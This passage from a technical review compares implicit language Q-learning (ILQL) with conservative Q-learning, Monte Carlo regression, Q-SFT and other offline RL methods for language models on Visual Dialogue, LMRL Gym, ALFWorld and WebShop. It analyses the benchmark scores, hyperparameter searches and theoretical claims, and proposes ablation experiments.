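| Upper expectile (ILQL) | −5.57 | −5.89 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7.32 | −5.57 (CHAI) |

Using tokens as actions helped the two methods that back up only recorded actions, but conservative Q-learning did far better with utterances. This may be because its token version takes a maximum over GPT-2's entire vocabulary, where many values are untrained, while CHAI, the utterance version, compares only a few plausible utterances written by a language model. The poor result for the single-step method with utterances is harder to explain. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.7 improved the utterance version of implicit Q-learning by about 1.5 points, more than four times the gain with tokens, but raising it further to 0.9 made almost no difference.

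For the utterance methods, the number of samples mattered more than the expectile level once τ was above 0.5. At τ = 0.7, the score rose from −7.08 with 4 samples to −6.04 with 8 and −5.89 with 16. If one in ten of the behaviour model's questions avoids a yes/no answer, the chance of sampling at least one such question is 34 per cent with 4 samples, 57 per cent with 8 and 81 per cent with 16. A token-level model can start with "What" because that token has the highest Q, so it doesn't need a good question to appear among the samples.

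Sampling a dialogue on one T4 GPU took 5.1 seconds with ILQL, 12.1 with CHAI and 22.1 with the utterance version of ILQL. These times include optimisations specific to each method, and hardware that can generate many candidates in parallel would narrow the gap. CHAI's greater disadvantage is in training, where it needs alternative utterances for every recorded one. Its score equals ILQL's, so the advantages of token-level ILQL over CHAI on this task are speed and convenience.

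### How the values are learned

Snell and colleagues also report the standard deviation of each method's score across the settings they tried. They take ILQL's low standard deviation as evidence that it is easy to tune.

| Method (tokens as actions) | Best score | Spread across settings | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 | τ and β |
| Single-step | −5.91 | 0.35 | β |
| Decision Transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 | Requested return |
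| Conservative Q-learning | −7.32 | 1.98 | α and β |
| ψ-learning | −10.05 | 0.60 | Reward scale and β |

The closest comparison is with conservative Q-learning, which uses the same networks and likelihood term as ILQL but a different target for Q. Conservative Q-learning backs up the highest Q in the vocabulary, while ILQL backs up V. With α = 1.0 in both cases and tokens chosen by Q alone, conservative Q-learning scores −7.32, the single-step method −5.91 and ILQL at τ = 0.7 −5.57. Restricting the backup to recorded tokens therefore gained 1.4 points, and replacing their mean with an expectile gained another 0.3. On this reward, avoiding the values of unseen tokens mattered much more than approximating a maximum.

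The spread is a poor measure of how hard each method is to tune, because the searches differed. Conservative Q-learning's figure covers values of α from 0.1 to 10. It scored between −10.08 and −12.92 at 0.1, and about −11.8 at 10. For ILQL, Snell and colleagues tuned α by hand and then held it at 1.0. With α also fixed at 1.0, conservative Q-learning's spread over the four values of β is only 0.19, compared with 0.42 for ILQL at τ = 0.7. Nobody has published a test of ILQL with α at 0.1 and 10 on this task. CHAI's spread of 1.11 has the same problem, because most of the variation comes from poor results at α = 10 and from using fewer samples. With 16 samples, it scored −5.62 at α = 0.1 and −5.57 at α = 1.0.

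ψ-learning is the method that Jaques and colleagues applied to chatbots. Its target for Q is

r/c + log π_β(a | h) + γ · log Σ exp Q̂(h′, a′)

where c scales the reward and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The last logarithm is never smaller than the highest Q̂ in the sum, so an overrated unseen token raises the target just as it does in ordinary Q-learning. Snell and colleagues found training unstable even after cutting the learning rate to a tenth of ILQL's, and the output was often incomprehensible. With c = 1 the score was −10.05 at every β, which suggests that differences in Q were large enough to overrule the behaviour model each time. They concede that more careful tuning might help, so the result is weak evidence against the method itself.

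The spread in Decision Transformer's scores means something different, because its twelve scores come from different target returns, from −11 to 0, and a low target should produce a low return. But most changes in the target hardly affected the score. The model scored −10.57 with a target of −11 and −10.30 with a target of −5. Only a target of 0, the best possible return, raised the score to −6.70.

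### Which features the value heads use

ILQL trains its whole value transformer with backups. *Digi-Q* tested this choice for larger models. Its main version freezes a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and trains only a small network on top, about 1 per cent of the parameters. With features from the unmodified model, the success rate was 31.9 per cent. Fine-tuning the model before freezing it, to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen, raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. Without this step, Q tended not to vary with the action, much like V, so a policy could not use it to choose between actions.

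Training all of a 3-billion-parameter model with backups gave less accurate advantages for the same computation, and further training eventually made them worse. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing the sign of the advantage with human labels for 483 situations. GPT-2 small may be small enough to avoid this problem, or ILQL's likelihood term may help stabilise training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it used neither an expectile nor the likelihood term.

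*Digi-Q* also compared backups with fitting Q directly to observed returns, and the direct fit reached 37.5 per cent. It finishes training the values before changing the policy, and it fits V to an average over actions, so both versions should estimate roughly the value of the original policy. If they do, the 20-point gap comes from the noise in single returns, not from repeated improvement. The two versions would perform equally if every history were unique and the networks fitted their targets exactly, so the gap is also evidence that large networks share information between similar situations.

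### Best scores from unequal searches

Snell and colleagues report the best setting for each method, which they chose using the same test scores they publish. This favours methods with more settings. On the yes/no reward, ILQL had twelve settings and the single-step method had four. If all the settings were equally good and their errors independent, with a standard error of 0.13, the best of twelve would beat the best of four by about 0.08 on average, which is a quarter of ILQL's lead.

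Several hyperparameter searches also stopped while scores were still improving. Imitation of the best dialogues scored −9.10 with the top 30 per cent, −8.91 with the top 20 per cent and −7.48 with the top 10 per cent, but Snell and colleagues did not try a stricter filter. The utterance version of ILQL did best with the largest number of samples they tried, and AWR did best with the smallest β. ILQL's best τ was the lowest value above 0.5 that they tried on this task, so 0.6 might have done better.

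The wording of the reward mattered about as much as some of these choices. A questioner trained with the longer list of penalised phrases scored −5.42 when judged on the plain yes/no reward, slightly better than the −5.57 of the one trained for that reward. The difference is within the noise, but it would make sense, because the longer list also penalises yes/no questions that draw answers like "it appears so", which the plain reward misses. This gives the network a more consistent signal about which questions to avoid.

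## How has the method fared against simpler and newer ones?

A group that included two of ILQL's inventors, Snell and Levine, made the first broad comparison of ILQL with other methods. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) has eight text tasks, each with a fixed dataset for training and a simulator for testing. Five are games: finding a way through a maze, carrying stale food to the fridge in a ten-room house, Wordle, chess, and chess endgames. The other three are conversations with a language model. The trained model must identify a hidden object in Twenty Questions, identify a hidden city in Guess My City, and negotiate a sale in Car Dealer. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2025) later presented the benchmark at the machine-learning conference ICML, again with five games and three conversations. The scores below come from the 2023 version.

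### A baseline without backups

The most informative rival in the benchmark is also the simplest. For each recorded token, the Monte Carlo method adds up the discounted rewards that followed in that recording and fits Q to the sum, minimising

[ Q(hₜ, aₜ) − (rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …) ]²

The Monte Carlo method needs no expectile and no backups. Like the single-step method, it estimates the value of the recorded speakers' behaviour, but it uses observed outcomes as targets. The single-step method instead learns from its own estimate for the next token, which is called bootstrapping. When generating, the Monte Carlo method adds a multiple of its values to the behaviour model's log-probabilities, as ILQL does.

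Abdulhai and colleagues score every task on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the average return in the dataset and 100 is the highest return, with linear interpolation between these points. The two halves of the scale can cover very different ranges of return. In Twenty Questions, where every question that doesn't name the object loses a point, moving from 50 to 100 means asking 4.7 fewer questions. In chess, the lower half spans about 400 points of return and the upper half less than one.

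| Task | Imitation | Filtered imitation | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| House, location shown | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
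| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL beats filtered imitation everywhere except in Car Dealer, and it beats PPO in six of the ten rows, although PPO could gather new experience. It clearly beats Monte Carlo in the maze and the house, narrowly beats it in Wordle, and loses to it in all three conversation tasks.

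The maze was built in a way that favours repeated backups. Abdulhai and colleagues divided it into three parts and kept each recording within one part, so only recordings that begin in the goal's part reach the goal. In the other two parts, the observed returns don't indicate which way to go. ILQL averaged −6.97 with its position shown, almost equal to the −6.84 of the shortest routes, while Monte Carlo averaged −48.1. The researchers set τ to 0.99 in the maze and 0.7 on all the other tasks. A high τ is safe when the position is visible, because there are then no lucky outcomes to overvalue.

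The data for the house task were recorded in a similar way, using two programmed players. One moved well only in the half of the house nearer the kitchen, the other only in the farther half, and both moved at random elsewhere. With its location shown, ILQL delivered the food in 88 per cent of its attempts, against 63 per cent for Monte Carlo. In Wordle, its lead over Monte Carlo was smaller, at 0.12 of a guess, about the same as its lead over the single-step method on the games from Twitter.

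We can learn almost nothing from the chess row. The scores near 47 look respectable only because the scale's minimum is so low. About a quarter of ILQL's and Monte Carlo's moves were illegal, and none of the trained models won a full game.

### Are backups harder on complex text?

Abdulhai and colleagues observe that Monte Carlo does better on tasks with more complex text, and suggest that full bootstrapping may be harder to scale to such tasks. The three conversations fit this account, but two other tasks do not. Chess endgames use a compact notation with no natural language, yet Monte Carlo won 69 per cent of the 645 test positions and ILQL won 57 per cent. That gap is almost five standard errors, so the choice of positions does not explain it. The house task describes rooms in prose, yet ILQL leads by a wide margin.

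Some of the conversational gaps are also smaller than they appear from the scores. In Twenty Questions, Monte Carlo needed 0.3 fewer questions than ILQL. If results vary between games as much as they do in the dataset, each method would have to play about 580 games for a difference that small to reach two standard errors. In Guess My City, the published raw returns are −11.2 for Monte Carlo and −12.5 for ILQL. The benchmark's formula turns ILQL's return into a score of about 81, not 75. This roughly halves its deficit, though a difference of 1.3 questions is still substantial.

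Model size and β, the weight given to the learned values, also changed along with the complexity of the text. The games used GPT-2 small, the guessing conversations GPT-2 medium, and Car Dealer GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. In the conversations, β was 16 for Monte Carlo but 4 for ILQL. A difference of 0.3 in Q multiplies a token's odds by 3.3 at β = 4 and by about 120 at β = 16. Raising β from 4 to 16 improved ILQL's score in Visual Dialogue by almost a full point, so a low β may have lowered its score here too. But the two methods can learn values on different scales, so the best β may differ between them.

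How often situations recur explains the results better than whether the task involves language. Backups help most when recorded episodes pass through the same situations. The maze and the house have few distinct situations, and a million Wordle games over a list of 400 words share many histories. In the endgame data, however, 93 per cent of positions are unique, and long conversations probably repeat even less. This lack of overlap explains why ILQL loses its advantage over Monte Carlo, but not why it does worse. If a network fitted unique histories exactly, both methods would learn the same values, so something else must make ILQL's values worse.

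GPT-4 outscored every trained model in both guessing games, with 95.7 in Twenty Questions and 92.3 in Guess My City, using only a few examples in its prompt and no training on the tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues think it did well because they built the simulators from conversations produced by a related model, GPT-3.5.

### Learning values without a new head

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, blame the way ILQL adds values to a language model. A pretrained model already assigns a sensible probability to every token, but ILQL computes Q with a new, randomly initialized head on top of the transformer, so the value network has to relearn which tokens are plausible. They also criticize the loss, which fits Q-values to targets that move as the network learns, and cite evidence that this kind of regression becomes unstable in large networks.

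*QLASS* (2025) makes a related choice in initializing the value network that guides its agent's search from a language model already trained in the agent's environment, to preserve that model's knowledge. Its other objections to deep Q-learning, such as the difficulty of exploring by generating random text, concern learning by interaction and don't apply to learning from a fixed dataset.

Q-SFT stores values in the probabilities themselves. It assumes that the total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1, which rescaling can usually arrange. For a recorded token a after history h, it first computes a weight from the next history:

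w = r + γ · max over a′ of [ p(a′ | h′) / π_β(a′ | h′) ]

Here p comes from a slowly updated copy of the model being trained, and π_β is an ordinary behaviour model. The training loss is then

−w · log p(a | h) − (1 − w) · [ average of log p(a′ | h) over all other tokens a′ ]

At w = 1 this is ordinary fine-tuning on the recorded token. At w = 0 the loss spreads all the probability over the other tokens.

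The running example, with its rewards divided by ten, shows why p comes to contain values. The three tokens have frequencies of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and values of 0, 0.4 and 1. Cross-entropy is lowest when p equals the average target. The middle token has a frequency of 0.4 and a weight of 0.4, so its p is 0.16, while the best token has a frequency of 0.1 and a weight of 1, so its p is 0.10. The remaining 0.74 goes almost entirely to the tens of thousands of other tokens, about 0.000015 to each. Dividing p by the frequency recovers the values 0.4 and 1, and the backup uses this ratio.

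Hong and colleagues state a theorem about these probabilities for any token whose optimal value Q* is not negligible:

Q*(h, a) ≥ p(a | h) ≥ π_β(a | h) · Q*(h, a)

The lower bound holds because spreading the leftover can only add to a token's probability. The proof of the upper bound has a gap. It shows that p is no greater than its own backup target, but this doesn't imply that p is no greater than Q*. The target contains the ratio p/π_β, which by the lower bound is at least as large as the true value, so the target can exceed Q*.

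The failure occurs, for example, when eleven tokens are possible, all equally common, and each ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. By symmetry, training gives each token a probability of 1/11, the same as its frequency, so every ratio is 1 even though every token is worth 0.5. If one recorded token always leads to this history and there is no discount, that token's weight is 1 and its p rises to 1, twice the true value of 0.5.

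With GPT-2's vocabulary, the distortion is slight for common tokens, but a token with a one-in-a-million probability under the behaviour model would have a ratio of about 15 in the example above. A maximum over the whole vocabulary would select such a token, so the backup needs a cap or a filter on candidates. Without one, it brings back the problem with unseen tokens that the expectile avoids.

### Does Q-SFT do better than ILQL?

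The sampler uses the familiar rule with p in place of Q, choosing tokens in proportion to π_β(a | h) · exp(β · p(a | h)). If training fits the loss exactly, p is close to frequency times value, so a rare good token gets only a small boost. In the example, at β = 8, the middle token's share rises from 40 to 67 per cent while the best token's stays at about 10. Conservative estimates protect against rare tokens with inflated values, but here they also keep the sampler from favouring rare tokens that are really good.

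Hong and colleagues nevertheless report strong results. They set β to 8 for chess, 4 for Wordle and 1 for the other language tasks. In ALFWorld, the last task in the table, an agent uses text and images to find and move household objects. The ALFWorld figures are average success rates over six kinds of task.

| Task | Starting weights | Imitation | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Random | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
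| Wordle | Random | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | Pretrained GPT-2 medium | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld | Pretrained LLaVA-1.6 | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% |

The column of starting weights best supports their diagnosis. The researchers trained the chess and Wordle models from scratch because the notation looks so unlike ordinary text. Those models had no pretrained probabilities to discard, and Q-SFT and ILQL scored about the same, allowing for the noise in averages over 100 games. Q-SFT did better only on the two tasks with pretrained models. It needed 1.1 fewer questions than ILQL to find the object, and it succeeded more than twice as often in the household tasks.

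In a robot experiment in the same work, Hong and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch to pick up and place objects, and compared Q-SFT with Q-transformer, a regression-based Q-learning method for robots. Q-SFT succeeded 94 per cent of the time at picking up and 64 per cent at placing, compared with 92 and 68 per cent for Q-transformer. Q-SFT learned faster at first, but the cross-entropy loss alone brought little benefit by the end of training. This weakens the complaint that regression is unstable, at least for a network of that size, and leaves the loss of pretrained knowledge as the more promising explanation.

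On ALFWorld, ILQL did worse than imitation on four of the six kinds of task. At picking up an object and placing it, for example, it scored 28 per cent against imitation's 38 per cent. ILQL with β set to 0 is imitation, so a careful search over β should not do worse than imitation except by chance. Either the learned values must have been misleading at the setting used, or value training must have damaged the text in some other way.

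The comparison by model size supports the same conclusion but is harder to assess. On Twenty Questions, Hong and colleagues trained both methods with GPT-2 medium and with models about two and five times as large, using only a tenth of the dialogues. Q-SFT led by a large margin with the bigger models. They published the result only as a chart. Because every run used the reduced dataset, the comparison does not show whether the lead would persist with plenty of data.

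The Q-SFT study also omits Monte Carlo, which uses regression on observed returns. ILQL's score of −14.2 on Twenty Questions in that study matches its raw score in LMRL Gym, where Monte Carlo scored −13.9. If the two setups are comparable, Monte Carlo achieves about a quarter of Q-SFT's improvement over ILQL. Other scores differ too much between the studies to compare this way. At chess, for example, imitation averaged −22.3 in LMRL Gym and 0.11 in the Q-SFT study, although both describe the rewards in the same way.

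On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Hong and colleagues compared Q-SFT with an offline version of ArCHer instead of ILQL. ArCHer is a 2024 method whose critic estimates the value of whole utterances. Q-SFT scored 0.63, ArCHer 0.57 and imitation 0.55. These scores don't directly measure ILQL's performance.

### ILQL on models with eight and nine billion parameters

More recently, Verma and colleagues compared ILQL with Monte Carlo in their 2026 BOOST experiments, using larger models and the same kind of Q head for both methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Twenty Questions and Car Dealer, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen 3.5-9B on WebShop, for which GPT-4 had produced 2,000 recordings. To save memory on the larger models, they froze the base weights at reduced precision and trained small adapter matrices.

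Every model was tested on categories absent from its main training data, such as new kinds of object, makes of car or types of product. WebShop scores measure how much of the shopper's request the purchase satisfies. In Twenty Questions and Car Dealer, the score is the number of questions or turns left if the model succeeds, and zero if it fails. The low-data runs used 2.5 per cent of the Twenty Questions data, 10 per cent of Car Dealer and 30 per cent of WebShop.

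The last two columns of the table show the same methods with synthetic dialogues added and with BOOST's dialogue weights, learned from a small validation set.

| Task and model | Data | Monte Carlo | ILQL | Monte Carlo with BOOST | ILQL with BOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen 3.5-9B | Low | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | Low | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | High | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
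| Car Dealer, GPT-2 | Low | 26.73 | 27.22 | 40.92 | 34.91 |
| Car Dealer, GPT-2 | High | 32.27 | 35.33 | 41.42 | 37.36 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Low | 1.01 | 0.38 | 3.46 | 0.53 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | High | 2.22 | 2.60 | 3.48 | 5.83 |

Without BOOST, ILQL scores higher than Monte Carlo in five of the seven rows. Only four of the seven differences exceed two standard errors. Two favor ILQL (WebShop with little data and Car Dealer with a lot), and two favor Monte Carlo (Twenty Questions with little data and WebShop with a lot). With BOOST, Monte Carlo scores higher in six rows, but ILQL has by far the best Twenty Questions score in the table. The standard errors are based on 64 test episodes per score and exclude variation between training runs, which could reorder several of these results.

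The results in the table follow no simple rule about data or language. More data raised Monte Carlo by 0.14 on WebShop with Llama-3-8B and ILQL by only 0.01, but ILQL gained more on Twenty Questions. Car Dealer has some of the richest language in LMRL Gym. ILQL trailed Monte Carlo on that task in the LMRL Gym results but leads in this table before reweighting. BOOST's weighting of the dialogues often matters more than the choice between the two value targets. On Car Dealer with little data, it raised Monte Carlo by 14 points, while the two methods were half a point apart before reweighting.

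Both methods generated text without the behaviour model here, which keeps the comparison fair but may worsen both results. Verma and colleagues report no plain imitation baseline, so the table doesn't show whether learning values was worth the extra effort on the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models.

None of these comparisons uses a model near the size of today's leading systems. The closest is a single regime of WebShop with Qwen 3.5-9B, where ILQL's lead of 0.07 over Monte Carlo is smaller than its standard error.

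### The expectile, bootstrapping or the new heads

ILQL's weaker results have at least three possible causes. The expectile may overvalue lucky outcomes, bootstrapping may pass errors from one token to the next, and the new heads may make poor use of the language model's pretraining. ILQL differs from Monte Carlo in both the expectile and bootstrapping, and from Q-SFT in its heads, its loss and the way it approximates a maximum. Separating the causes requires comparisons that change one thing at a time.

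| Comparison | What it isolates | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo and ILQL at τ = 0.5 | Bootstrapping | In *Digi-Q*, 37.5% success with observed returns and 58.0% with backups |
| ILQL at τ = 0.5 and at a higher τ | The expectile | In Visual Dialogue, −5.91 at τ = 0.5 and −5.57 at τ = 0.7 |
| New heads and reused token probabilities, with the same targets and loss | The new heads | Q-SFT and ILQL, though their targets and losses also differ |

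The tests that varied τ on text did not include Twenty Questions, where an upper expectile could be harmful. Suppose four objects still fit the answers and the recorded players each guess a different one, so one of them succeeds. The true chance of success is 25 per cent. If the network memorises the four outcomes, an expectile at τ = 0.7 gives an estimate of 44 per cent, because the lucky guess is counted as a better choice. The model might then guess too early instead of asking a question that narrows the field. Monte Carlo can memorise the same outcomes, but it does not pass an inflated estimate back to earlier questions.

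ILQL does well on Wordle, even though Wordle also involves lucky guesses. The Wordle data has a million games over only 400 words, so it includes many outcomes for similar guesses, and Q can average over more of them before the expectile is applied. This would explain why luck hurts ILQL in one guessing game and not in the other, but nobody has tested it directly.

Bootstrapping has a different weakness, which is that a reward takes more updates to influence a choice when more tokens separate the two. A typical Twenty Questions dialogue has about 15 questions, or roughly 100 tokens from the questioner. With the original slow target copy, a reward could need about 20,000 updates to cross those tokens, or 26 passes through LMRL Gym's 100,000 dialogues in batches of 128. The real delay is probably much shorter, partly because each question brings its own immediate penalty. Monte Carlo has no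 such delay because the first update at every token uses the full return.

On this account, backups struggle with complex text specifically because the utterances are long. That would not explain the chess endgames, where a move takes only a few tokens. Bootstrapping also can't be harmful in general, since Q-SFT uses it too, and *Digi-Q* did better with it than without.

The new heads alone cannot explain why ILQL scores below Monte Carlo, because Monte Carlo also uses new heads. They could lower both methods' scores, as the Q-SFT study's comparison of pretrained and randomly initialised models suggests. They could also make bootstrapping worse, because a new head's first outputs are close to arbitrary and ILQL uses them as targets, whereas Monte Carlo trains the same head on real returns from the start.

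Twenty Questions would be a good test for separating these effects, since ILQL has performed worse than both rival methods there. The core experiment should compare Monte Carlo, ILQL at τ = 0.5 and ILQL at τ = 0.7, with identical heads, several training runs and the same search over β. If ILQL matches Monte Carlo at 0.5 but does worse at 0.7, the expectile is the cause. If it already does worse at 0.5, the cause is bootstrapping.

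Testing the heads would take another pair of runs, both trained on observed returns to exclude the effects of the expectile and bootstrapping. Both would apply Q-SFT's weighted loss to the model's token probabilities, but one would start with the pretrained output layer and the other with a randomly initialized one. Any difference in results would come from the pretrained output layer, and repeating the pair on a larger model would show whether the benefit of pretraining that layer grows with model size.
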